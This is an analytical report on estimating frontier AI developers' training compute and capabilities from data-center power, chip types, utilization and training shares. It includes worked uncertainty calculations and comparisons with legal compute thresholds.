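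Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given a recent figure for final training runs alone. If final runs take 10 to 23% of R&D computing, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, they would account for about 5 to 11% of OpenAI's total computing in 2025 and 6 to 15% of Anthropic's in early 2026. If a single 100-day run used a full year's worth of that share, it would occupy roughly 20 to 55% of a developer's chips. This range is only a rough guide, because the 23% comes from a much smaller company and Anthropic's R&D figure is a minimum.

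### Shares of dollars, chips and energy

Most of the figures in the table measure money, and none measures energy. Spending is a poor guide to chip use when a developer pays different prices per chip-hour. Dwarkesh reports that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, roughly twice the going hourly rate for short-term rental. Suppose a developer spends equally on inference and training, but pays twice as much per chip-hour for training because it needs a large, secure cluster. Training then gets only a third of the chip time.

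The training share also depends on the unit when training and inference run on different chips. A developer with 100,000 H100s serving customers and 100,000 GB300s in training has half its chips in training, but those chips account for 61% of its IT power and 71% of its H100e. If the second formula starts from H100e, the training share has to be 71%.

### Company, site and month

A developer's average inference share is a poor estimate of the share at any one of its sites. Suppose a developer has two sites with 100,000 identical chips each, one serving customers and the other doing research. The company's inference share is 50%, but the sites' shares are 100% and 0%. If the developer launches a popular model and has to use half of the research site for customers for one month, the company's share rises to 75% that month and averages 52% over the year. An analyst who applied that 52% to the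 research site in a normal month would wrongly conclude that about half of its chips were serving customers.

Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it may well move work between sites. It doesn't disclose how it decides which work runs at which site.

A site's electricity use may offer more direct evidence of a training run. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) could usually tell a large training run from inference by the regular rise and fall in power use, but all their data were synthetic.

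Some inference for a developer's models doesn't appear in the developer's figures. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its cloud customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting those chips would add about 25%, and at most 50%, to OpenAI's total. If half of OpenAI's own computing goes to inference, the extra 25% raises the inference share to 60%.

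A Microsoft site full of OpenAI's models may have no capacity available for OpenAI's training, because inference may be using all of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue from that inference after it renegotiated its deal with Microsoft in April 2026.

### Owners and users

SpaceXAI owns both Colossus sites but has rented out much of their capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's filing describes a larger commitment, about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

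Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, as users of Colossus 2, but doesn't say how much of it each uses. The 110,000 GPUs that Google rents may also be there, since they are a mix of GB200s and GB300s, the two types in Colossus 2, but Epoch doesn't list Google as a user.

At the price Google reportedly pays per GPU, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would rent about 380,000 GPUs, while Colossus 2 had roughly 440,000 in June. Anthropic's payments also cover the older chips in Colossus 1, so 380,000 isn't a count of the GPUs it rents at Colossus 2, but the figure suggests that SpaceXAI may be left with a fairly small part of what it owns. An analyst who attributed both sites to SpaceXAI would greatly overestimate its training capacity and underestimate Anthropic's.

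Different users of a data center may be working on the same project. For example, SpaceXAI and Cursor agreed to share Colossus computing to develop models together, so chips listed under each company could be used for the same run.

At Google, the uncertainty is about how computing is split between the company's own divisions. Google expected just over half of its machine-learning computing to go to its cloud business in 2026, including some that runs Google's own Gemini models for paying companies. The rest goes to Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, and to internal uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind and the inference for its models use slightly less than half of Google's total. It estimates that DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Google had roughly 4 million in operation, so DeepMind's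 share could be anywhere from a quarter to almost two-thirds.

Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. Outside analysts estimated in mid-2025 that Meta split its computing about equally between these recommendation systems and frontier AI. Meta made frontier AI a priority late that year, so the balance has probably shifted toward it. Recommendation systems also need training, and many are large transformers, so a Meta site known to be training a model isn't necessarily training a frontier language model.

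Meta also began renting computing from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025, so some of its work runs in other companies' data centers. A Google data center could be running work for DeepMind, Google's advertising business, Meta or Anthropic.

If a site's user is unknown, an analyst shouldn't assume that it is a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, measured in H100e. The chance is probably higher for the very largest sites, several of which are known to be used by one of these developers.

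### The present share and the possible share

A developer's present share is the part of its chips that it now assigns to a training run. Its possible share, the part it could assign if it gave the run priority over other work, can be several times larger. In early 2026, Anthropic's final runs may have taken 6 to 15% of its computing over the year, but at least 66% was going to training, research and internal use. Anthropic could in principle have put much of that into one run without turning away customers.

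The share of chips a developer now uses for a training run is usually the better guide to the share its next model will get. A large change would disrupt both research and sales, and sales revenue pays for future computing and helps persuade investors to fund more.

The reason to use the possible share is that a developer's past choices don't limit what it can do next. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though its fleet roughly quadrupled in H100e during 2025. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI's computing had grown relative to the size of its training runs, which left room for a much larger run. Anyone who judged OpenAI's capability by the size of GPT-5's run would have underestimated it. A government that wants to know whether a company could train a model above some threshold therefore needs the possible share.

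Moving chips from serving customers to training can be very expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue on $2.4 billion of serving costs, or about $6.80 per dollar spent on serving. Moving a tenth of that serving capacity to training would have freed less than 3% of Anthropic's computing and, if revenue fell in proportion, cost it $1.6 billion in sales over the six months. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was only about $1.60 per dollar spent on inference, assuming inference took half of its cloud bill, so the same move would have cost less in sales and freed more chips.

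Developers also have a reason to limit the share of computing they spend on inference. Dwarkesh argues that a lab that spent most of its computing on inference would in effect be declaring that AI progress had stalled, because more training would no longer be worth the money. Anthropic's behavior fits this argument. The company has said that customers want more computing than it can supply, yet it kept about two-thirds of its computing for purposes other than inference.

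A developer can take chips from experiments without losing revenue at first, but it uses experiments to choose the design for the large run. Stopping them for long would risk spending months of computing on a poor design. That risk may be lower for companies behind the frontier, which Denain and Wu suggest can skip some experiments by learning from published research and the output of leading models. MiniMax's relatively high share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't.

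Contracts affect the share available for training differently for tenants and owners. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum payments. At least the payments to Amazon and Google are due regardless of how much computing Anthropic uses, so moving chips it already rents from them to training wouldn't raise the bill. Getting more chips quickly is harder. Anthropic links its recent efficiency to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and short-term computing typically costs more per unit.

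An owner can't train on chips it has rented to another company until the contract ends. The fixed periods of SpaceXAI's contract with Anthropic end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If SpaceXAI gave notice as soon as those periods ended, it would get the chips back between about April and June. It could therefore use a much larger share of its chips for a run that starts in the summer of 2027 than for one that starts now. Anthropic could lose the same chips, so an analyst shouldn't count them for both companies in the same month.

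A training run also needs chips that can work together. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, spread over many sites, and it can't easily combine them in one run. Even with similar chips, distance between sites is an obstacle, as SpaceX reportedly found at Colossus 1. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's Indiana campus had Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, out of the roughly 1.2 million H100e the company used in total. A run confined to that campus could have used at most about 42% of Anthropic's computing, even if the company had stopped serving customers.

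## How wide the combined uncertainty is

Suppose an analyst knows that a site has 300 MW of facility power, that its owner buys Nvidia's newest GPUs, and that a developer is probably using it for a large training run. For many sites, an outsider can't learn much more than this. From these facts, the two formulas put the run at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4's training compute, but the true figure could easily be a third of that or three times as much.

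### From 300 MW to a training run

| Step | Value used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | Peak PUE of 1.3 | 231 MW |
| Accelerators | 2,090 W of IT power per GB200 | 110,000 GPUs |
| Computing capacity | 2.53 H100e per GB200 | 279,000 H100e |
| Peak rate | 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s per H100e | 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Training rate with all chips | MFU of 20%, 8-bit basis | 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Training rate of the run | Half the chips | 5.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
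| Training compute | 90 days | 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

The power per GPU is open to some dispute. SpaceX's filing implies about 2,180 W per GB200, including the 14% for network and storage, which would give 106,000 GPUs and 268,000 H100e, only 4% lower.

The choice of MFU matters more. In the documentation for its database of AI models, Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30 to 50%, and its worked example uses the 16-bit peak. The middle of that range, 40%, is equivalent to 20% of the 8-bit peak. Using 30% of the 8-bit peak would raise the result to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but that utilization is very high. Of the published values converted earlier, only the 8-bit benchmarks of Llama models exceed it.

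### How the errors combine

Every step multiplies or divides, so the errors multiply too. If the true IT power is 1.4 times the estimate and the true MFU is 1.6 times the estimate, the true training compute is about 2.2 times the estimate. If the true power is 1.4 times the estimate but the true MFU is the estimate divided by 1.6, the two errors nearly cancel, and the compute estimate is about 14% too high.

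Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. When independent errors add, their variances (the average squared errors) add as well, so the combined spread is the square root of the sum of the squares:

ln F = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + …]

Here each f is an 80% factor, and F is the 80% factor for the final result. A factor of 1.4 means an 80% chance that the true value is between the estimate divided by 1.4 and the estimate multiplied by 1.4. The rule holds exactly if the logarithm of each error follows a normal distribution, because an 80% range then always extends 1.28 standard deviations either way.

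For example, combining a factor of 1.4 for power with a factor of 1.15 for PUE gives 1.44, whereas multiplying them would give 1.61. Because the errors are squared, a small error adds very little to a large one.

The table lists a factor for each step. Only the factor for power is a published figure. The others are illustrative assumptions that roughly fit the evidence on each step.

| Source of error | 80% factor | Basis | Share of total squared error |
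|---|---|---|---|
| Power reading | 1.4 | Epoch AI | 9% |
| Peak PUE | 1.15 | Assumption | 2% |
| Chip type, with a known owner | 1.5 | Assumption | 14% |
| Power limits and reserves | 1.2 | Assumption | 3% |
| MFU | 1.6 | Assumption | 18% |
| Training share | 2 | Assumption | 40% |
| Run length | 1.5 | Assumption | 14% |

The four hardware errors combine to a factor of 1.8, so the site probably has between 157,000 and 496,000 H100e. All seven errors combine to a factor of 3.0, which puts training compute between 1.4 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

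Multiplying all seven factors gives 14, and a range from 3 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP. This range assumes that every error is at the edge of its 80% range and in the same direction. If the seven errors are independent, the chance that all of them are that high is one in ten million. Other combinations can also make the true value at least 14 times the estimate, but on these assumptions the total chance is still only about one in a thousand.

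Some of the assumed ranges are narrow. A factor of 1.5 around 90 days covers runs of 60 to 135 days, which leaves out Beam's 22 days of pre-training and the 30-day run at Nvidia, though both were smaller than a frontier run on this site would be. Raising the factor for run length to 2 would widen the overall factor from 3.0 to 3.4.

The training share fits the method least well. A factor of 2 around 50% gives a range of 25 to 100%, and a bell curve would put a tenth of the probability on impossible shares above 100%. The share can also be zero, which no multiplying factor can produce from 50%. The range of 1.4 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP therefore applies only if the site is hosting a large run, and the chance that it isn't needs a separate estimate.

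Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) provides a check on the square-root rule. It combines uncertain quantities by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for every input many times and records the spread of the results. Epoch says its input ranges involve some guesswork. For Google DeepMind, it multiplies three quantities, each with a 90% range: Google's total fleet (4.25 to 5.85 million H100e), the fraction of it in operation (55 to 88%), and DeepMind's share of that (32 to 67%). These ranges correspond to factors of 1.17, 1.26 and 1.45 either way. The square-root rule combines them into a factor of 1.59, the same as in Epoch's simulation, whereas multiplying them would give 2.15. As at the hypothetical site, uncertainty about how the owner divides up its chips contributes the most, over 60% of the squared total.

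### Which facts narrow the range most

An analyst who learns one of the quantities exactly can remove its factor from the sum. The table shows what remains:

| What the analyst learns | Factor for H100e | Factor for training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| IT power | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Chip type | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Run length | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| MFU | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Chip type and count | about 1 | 2.5 |
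| Training share | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Chip type, chip count and training share | about 1 | 1.9 |
| All of these except MFU | about 1 | 1.6 |

A disclosed chip count almost eliminates the hardware error, but training compute remains uncertain by a factor of 2.5 because how the chips are used is still unknown. Knowing what share of the chips the training run occupies would be more useful than knowing how many chips there are.

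Better satellite work helps even less. Averaging in a second, independent reading of the site's power, as good as the first, would reduce the uncertainty factor for power from 1.4 to about 1.27, and the factor for training compute from 3.0 to 2.9.

The count has to come with the chip type, since 100,000 GB200s have about 2.5 times the capacity of 100,000 H100s.

A disclosure can also improve estimates for other sites. The cloud company CoreWeave reported its GPU count and power at the end of 2023 and 2024. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, or 1,472 W per GPU. Epoch AI believes virtually all of the added GPUs were H100s or H200s, and its usual factors give 1,454 W per GPU, about 1% less. This is good evidence that the conversion works for large fleets of H100s, but it doesn't test the factors for newer racks.

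If the analyst doesn't know who owns the chips, the chip type becomes much harder to guess. With 231 MW of IT power, the site could have any of these:

| Accelerator | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 167,000 | 129,000 |
| H100 | 159,000 | 159,000 |
| Trainium2 | 265,000 | 174,000 |
| GB200 | 110,000 | 279,000 |
| Vera Rubin | 64,000 | 568,000 |

The Trainium2 row uses Epoch AI's estimate of 871 W of IT power per chip. The highest capacity is more than four times the lowest, so a factor of 2 is more reasonable than 1.5. Using 2 raises the hardware factor from 1.8 to 2.2 and the training-compute factor from 3.0 to 3.4. The site's opening date and location would usually rule out some of the rows.

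The chip count is a poor guide to capacity here, since the Vera Rubin site has the fewest chips and the most computing power. An analyst who mistakes GB200s for H100s will overestimate the number of chips and underestimate the computing power.

Guessing the wrong chip type matters less for a company's whole fleet than for a single building, because a fleet mixes many purchases, while a building may hold just one type of chip. When Epoch AI raised the assumed Trainium2 share of Anthropic's power from 20% to 80%, its estimate of Anthropic's compute fell by only 15%.

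### Errors that depend on each other

The square-root rule can give a range that is too wide or too narrow if the errors are correlated. The table's PUE error doesn't apply to a chip count based on Epoch's cooling model, so the hardware factor is then 1.75 instead of 1.78. The error returns if you start from Epoch's facility power and choose a different PUE. For example, if Epoch had used a PUE of 1.4 to get a facility power of 300 MW, dividing by 1.3 would give 8% more IT power than Epoch's own estimate.

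The errors in how chips are used, such as those in training share and run length, are probably correlated too. A developer that gives a run more chips can finish it sooner, so a high training share may go with a short run. When two errors have a correlation of ρ, the sum under the square root gains another term, 2ρ × ln f₁ × ln f₂. With a correlation of −0.5 between training share and run length, the factor for training compute falls from 3.0 to 2.6. But a developer may also give its most important run both more chips and more time. With a correlation of +0.5, the factor rises to 3.4. There is too little data on real runs to know which correlation is closer to the true one.

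Averaging across sites doesn't remove a bias that affects all of them. If the power estimates for 99 equal-sized sites were each uncertain by an independent factor of 1.4, their total would be uncertain by only 3 or 4%. But if the true IT overhead in large clusters is 1.21 instead of the assumed 1.14, every chip count is 6% too high, and so is the total.

The same problem can be larger in global estimates. Epoch AI calculated that all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, using a multiplier of 2.5 to convert rated chip power to facility power. That multiplier fits an H100 at a peak PUE of 1.2. The multiplier for a GB200 would be 2.1. If that were the average, the total would be about 25 GW, and a more accurate chip count wouldn't reveal the error.

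The factor of 3.0 also leaves out mistakes such as reading facility power as IT power or using an 8-bit peak with a 16-bit MFU. Each of these errors is either made or not, so a smooth range describes them badly. Epoch AI accounts for the first in its estimate for OpenAI, which disclosed 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Its simulation treats this figure as IT power in 90% of cases and as facility power in the other 10%, where it divides by a PUE of roughly 1.1 to 1.7. One reason Epoch favors IT power is that the other reading would give OpenAI a surprisingly low capacity of just over 1 million H100e.

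### Comparing two sites

Errors shared by two sites matter less when comparing their sizes. In November 2026, Epoch AI listed Stargate Abilene at 1,019,000 H100e on 824 MW of IT power and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at 769,000 H100e on 636 MW. By these figures, Abilene has 1.33 times as much computing capacity. If the true IT overhead is 1.21, both H100e figures are 6% too high, but the ratio is still 1.33.

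In logarithms, the error in a ratio is one site's error minus the other's, so errors common to both sites cancel. The ratio still includes the separate errors of both sites, which add up. It is therefore more certain than each site's own figure only if shared errors make up more than half of the squared error.

Suppose two sites have the same owner, chips and design. If they share their errors in chip type, PUE and power limits but have independent errors in power, the ratio of their H100e has an 80% factor of 1.6, compared with 1.8 for each site's own H100e. If the sites also have the same cooling equipment, they probably share part of the power error. If they share half of the squared power error, the ratio's factor falls to 1.4. If they share no errors, the factor is 2.3, and the ratio is less certain than either site's capacity.

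Uncertainty about chip efficiency can make it unclear which of two sites has more computing capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle site has more IT power than Abilene, at 1,037 MW, but Epoch AI lists it at only 818,000 H100e because it uses Trainium2 chips. That is 789 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,237 at Abilene. Amazon hasn't published official power figures for its Trainium2 servers, so Epoch AI allows for up to 1.2 times its central estimate of the chips' computing per megawatt. At that upper limit, New Carlisle would have about 980,000 H100e, almost as much as Abilene, and a small error in either site's power could put New Carlisle ahead.

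Growth at a single site is often the most reliable comparison. Epoch AI put Abilene at 510,000 H100e in late May 2026 and expected about twice that by November. If the new buildings have the same design and chips as the old ones, the site's capacity would double even if the 510,000 estimate is wrong.

Errors cancel less in comparisons of training compute, because two developers with similar buildings may still have quite different MFUs and training shares.

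### How wide published ranges are

Most published ranges cover 90% instead of 80%. At that level, the hypothetical site's uncertainty factor rises from 1.8 to 2.1 for hardware and from 3.0 to 4.1 for training compute.

Epoch AI gives 90% ranges for the compute of five AI developers and CoreWeave at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* covers Google's TPUs. In the table, the factor is the square root of the ratio of the highest value to the lowest.

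| Fleet or site | Range (H100e) | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 758,000–805,000 | 1.03 |
| SpaceXAI | 551,000–700,000 | 1.13 |
| Google's TPUs | 3.1–4.5 million | 1.20 |
| OpenAI | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.32 |
| Anthropic | 842,000–1.72 million | 1.43 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.59 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 606,000–1.64 million | 1.64 |
| Hypothetical 300 MW site | 134,000–584,000 | 2.1 |
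| Nvidia chips smuggled into China, 2024–2025 | 300,000–1.6 million | 2.3 |

The narrowest ranges belong to companies that have disclosed chips. OpenAI disclosed only power, while Anthropic's power figure comes from a leaked memo by OpenAI, its competitor. For DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, the main problem is that their parent companies use many chips for other things. The hypothetical site has a wider range than any of these developers, which makes sense for a single building with no disclosures. Only the smuggled chips, which nobody involved wants to report, have a wider one. (Epoch AI doesn't specify a confidence level for that range.)

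CoreWeave's range is probably too narrow. The company disclosed its power but not its GPU count for 2025, so Epoch assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. The range allows for errors in the estimate of that mix and in the time between purchase and installation, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave bought a different mix.

Epoch's check on its CoreWeave estimate is also weaker than it looks. Epoch multiplied CoreWeave's 850 MW by Abilene's ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt and got 734,000 H100e, close to its estimate of 781,000. That ratio used 590 MW as Abilene's IT power, but 590 MW is almost exactly the facility power of four buildings at 147 MW each. With the newer figure of 1,237 H100e per megawatt of IT power, the same check gives 1.05 million H100e. The original match seems to come from two offsetting errors, an Abilene ratio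 that was too low and the assumption that CoreWeave has the same ratio, when its many older H100s should put it well below Abilene.

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* database has no numerical ranges to compare. Its "Certainty" field grades how likely it is that a cluster exists in roughly the form described. But comparing its power estimates with those in the data center database shows how much two reasonable methods can differ. Epoch AI calculates a cluster's total power by multiplying the chips' TDP by 1.82 and then by a PUE, which averaged 1.14 for specialized AI facilities in 2023. At that PUE, the facility power per H100 is 1,452 W. The data center database uses almost the same number, 1,454 W, for IT power alone.

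Colossus 1 is a real example of the 300 MW case. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that it required about 300 MW in March 2025, when it had some 200,000 H100s and H200s. The cluster formula gives 290 MW for that many chips. The data center factors give 291 MW of IT power, or 349 to 407 MW for the whole site at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. An analyst who treated the 300 MW as facility power and assumed a PUE of 1.3 would estimate 159,000 GPUs, about 20% too few. That is well within the hardware range, even though the analyst would have known the chip type.

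For training compute, the closest comparison is the confidence grades in Epoch AI's model database. The 90% range is a factor of 3 either way for a "Confident" value, a factor of 10 for a "Likely" one, and a factor of 31 for a "Speculative" one. An estimate can be "Confident" if utilization is the only unknown. An estimate that relies almost entirely on plausible ranges for the hardware and training time is usually "Speculative", and Epoch gives its GPT-4 estimate as an example.

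Epoch would normally grade an estimate that starts from a building "Speculative" too, yet the hypothetical site's 90% factor is only 4.1. The gap is a reason to suspect that the assumptions behind the 4.1 understate the uncertainty, although Epoch's grades are broad and knowing the site's power rules out some possibilities. Converted to an 80% range, Epoch's factor of 31 is about 14, the same factor as when all seven errors at the 300 MW site go in one direction.

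## Judging which developers could train a frontier model

An estimate of training compute can be useful even if it could be off by a factor of 14. The estimate for the hypothetical 300 MW site is 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and even a fourteenth of that, 3 × 10^25, is three times the EU's threshold. But the estimate is too imprecise to determine whether the site could match Grok 4, because Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is well inside the range.

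The argument from a developer's power to its ability has five steps:

1. The developer controls a certain amount of power.
2. That power runs a certain amount of computing.
3. The developer can assign enough of that computing to one training run.
4. That amount is as much as a frontier run takes.
5. The developer could therefore train a frontier model.

Any of the first four claims can be false. The conclusion also assumes that a developer with enough computing has everything else it needs.

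### Whose power it is

A developer's announced gigawatts may include sites that don't exist yet. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of 10 GW of US computing capacity. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* notes that OpenAI had signed contracts for 3 GW of that in the previous 90 days. The company was using 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so treating the 10 GW as working capacity would have overstated its fleet about fivefold.

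Lists of sites can also give the wrong user or omit the user. Epoch AI's timeline of the largest sites lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, about 20 months before Anthropic agreed to rent it, apparently because the timeline applies the current user to every date. It lists no user for QTS Cedar Rapids, a site that Epoch projected would reach 990,000 H100e in November 2026.

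These problems are smaller if a developer discloses the total capacity it uses, regardless of who owns the buildings. OpenAI has done this, but analysts have to piece together totals for the other large developers.

### From gigawatts to a developer's computing

OpenAI reported 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It mostly rents under long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes it keeps its old chips and that each year's new capacity has the mix of chips Nvidia was selling shortly before. Epoch splits the new capacity among chip types by their share of power, not their share of chips sold. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500 W chip and a 1,000 W chip, Epoch would assign 60 MW of every 100 MW OpenAI added to the 1,500 W chip.

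This gives 1.74 million H100e for the end of 2025, or about 920 per megawatt. H100s provide 690 H100e per megawatt and GB200s about 1,210, so the result is plausible for a fleet that mixes the two.

The first estimate depends on one company's statement about its own power, so Epoch made a second from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch used these totals to estimate OpenAI's spending rate at the end of 2025, divided it by the rental price of a GPU-hour, and got 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the first estimate. The match is partly luck, since the two methods disagreed more for the end of 2024, when the spending method gave 506,000 H100e and the power method gave 384,000.

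Epoch converts the 1.4 GW that OpenAI's leaked memo gives for Anthropic into 1.19 million H100e. Tangermann writes in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* that the memo described OpenAI's lead as widening, so OpenAI had a motive to choose a low number for Anthropic.

Estimating Anthropic's fleet from its cloud spending probably gives too low a figure. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which would give it about 690,000 H100e if the two fleets were proportional to that year's spending. Epoch estimates that two Amazon sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 670,000 H100e between them, and Anthropic was probably the only user of both. If so, a total of 690,000 would leave only about 20,000 H100e for the Nvidia and Google chips Anthropic also rents.

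Anthropic's stock market filing explains much of the conflict. The company spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and Tom's Hardware gives $2.33 billion for the first half. The second half cost about $5 billion, more than twice as much as the first. Because the fleet was growing quickly, an estimate of its December size based on the full-year total would be too low.

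Google and Meta disclose no comparable figure for their AI labs. Alphabet's accounts include a category that consists mostly of shared AI research, which came to $16.8 billion in 2025, close to OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. Google also pays much less per unit of computing because it uses its own chips. Epoch takes this as weak evidence that Google DeepMind had around a million H100e for research alone. For Meta, the strongest evidence is a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it built in late 2024 for frontier models, about 15% of its AI computing at the time. That gives a rough minimum for the lab's share in 2024 but is little help in estimating the 2025 share.

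### How large a frontier run is

The lowest thresholds are the legal ones, 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California's law on frontier AI. Exceeding either no longer shows that a model is at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Even after a model is released, outsiders can't always tell whether its training compute exceeded a legal threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from 2025, took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but grades the estimate "Speculative". It reasons from the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably took 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and concludes that Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. That range is well above the EU's threshold but spans California's.

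A higher bar is the largest training run with a published estimate, Grok 4 (July 2025), at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders have little more than informal guesses about the training compute of closed models released in 2026.

The alternative is to extrapolate from the growth in training compute for frontier language models, which Epoch AI puts at four to five times a year, though with limited data after early 2025. At that rate, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would take 2 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That makes 2 × 10^27 FLOP a reasonable bar for mid-2026, but a developer's best model can fall well below the trend. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was OpenAI's new flagship.

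### The power a run needs

Turning the second formula around gives the computing that a run of a given size requires:

H100e needed = training FLOP / (1.979 × 10^15 × MFU × run length in seconds)

At an MFU of 35%, one H100e does about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 19,000 H100e. Dividing that count by the H100e per megawatt at a real site gives the IT power. In the table, the lower value in each power range uses Colossus 2's 1,175 H100e per megawatt, and the higher value uses Horinger's 476.

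| Training run (FLOP) | H100e at 35% MFU | IT power at 35% MFU (MW) | H100e at 20% MFU | IT power at 20% MFU (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | 1,900 | 1.6–3.9 | 3,200 | 2.8–6.8 |
| 10^26 (California) | 19,000 | 16–39 | 32,000 | 28–68 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 93,000 | 79–195 | 162,000 | 138–341 |
| 2 × 10^27 (trend for mid-2026) | 371,000 | 316–780 | 650,000 | 553–1,365 |

The 20% columns are the safer guide, since 35% of the 8-bit peak is close to what Nvidia's engineers get in benchmarks. All the values assume that every chip works on the training run. If only half do, the site needs twice the power.

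A run at the EU's threshold needs less than 7 MW in every case. A search of satellite images would not find it, because a developer could rent that much capacity inside an ordinary data center. Power estimates are useful for the larger runs.

To see which conclusions hold despite the uncertainty, suppose again that the analyst knows a site's facility power and that its owner buys Nvidia's newest GPUs. The analyst is now judging what the developer could do, so they can assume that all the chips are used for training and that the run lasts 90 days. The remaining uncertainty comes from the hardware errors (a factor of 1.8) and the MFU (a factor of 1.6), which the square-root rule combines into an 80% factor of 2.1.

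| Training run (FLOP) | 90% likely to be out of reach below | Even odds at | 90% likely to be within reach above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1.7 MW | 3.5 MW | 7 MW |
| 10^26 | 17 MW | 35 MW | 73 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 | 83 MW | 175 MW | 370 MW |
| 2 × 10^27 | 330 MW | 700 MW | 1,470 MW |

Using all its chips, the 300 MW site could do about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. It could almost certainly pass California's threshold. There is about an 80% chance that it could match Grok 4's training compute and about a 7% chance that it could reach 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

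Horinger is harder to judge. At an MFU of 20%, its 81,000 H100e would do 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, with an 80% range of 1.2 to 5.2 × 10^26. That is probably enough to cross California's threshold but not to train Grok 4. Poor software could lower the MFU further, and the chips may belong to several users who would never pool them.

The power figures in the table are for a 90-day training run. A developer that trains for longer needs fewer chips, so every power figure halves for a 180-day run.

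### One run on several sites

A developer may be able to do a training run that is too large for one of its sites, because it may have other sites and be able to train one model across several of them.

The network makes it difficult to train one model across two sites. Each site processes its own part of the text, and the sites have to combine their adjustments to the parameters regularly. For a model with 501 billion parameters, like Beam, a full set of adjustments takes up about a terabyte at two bytes each. A connection that carries a terabit per second needs eight seconds to send it. If a training step otherwise takes 20 seconds and the chips wait during the exchange, the run loses almost 30% of its speed. Developers can reduce the loss by sending data while the chips are still calculating, or by combining adjustments less often, though the model may then learn less from each step.

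Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because the chips that generate attempts only need to receive new parameters occasionally and send back finished text. An analyst who looks for one huge building could therefore miss much of the training, even when all the pre-training happens at a single site.

Attempts to link data centers for training have had mixed results. SpaceX reportedly struggled to join Colossus 1 with sites only about ten miles away. Google wrote in its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models that it had trained the largest of them across several data centers. Developers also have a growing reason to link sites. Epoch AI found that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, developers could compensate by using more chips, including those in other clusters.

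Connecting two sites can give a developer enough compute to train a frontier model, even if the connection slows training. Suppose a developer has two sites with 80,000 H100e each. At an MFU of 35%, a run the size of Grok 4's needs 93,000 H100e for 90 days, so neither site is large enough alone. If the connection reduces their combined speed by 40%, their 160,000 H100e still do the work of 96,000, which is enough for the run.

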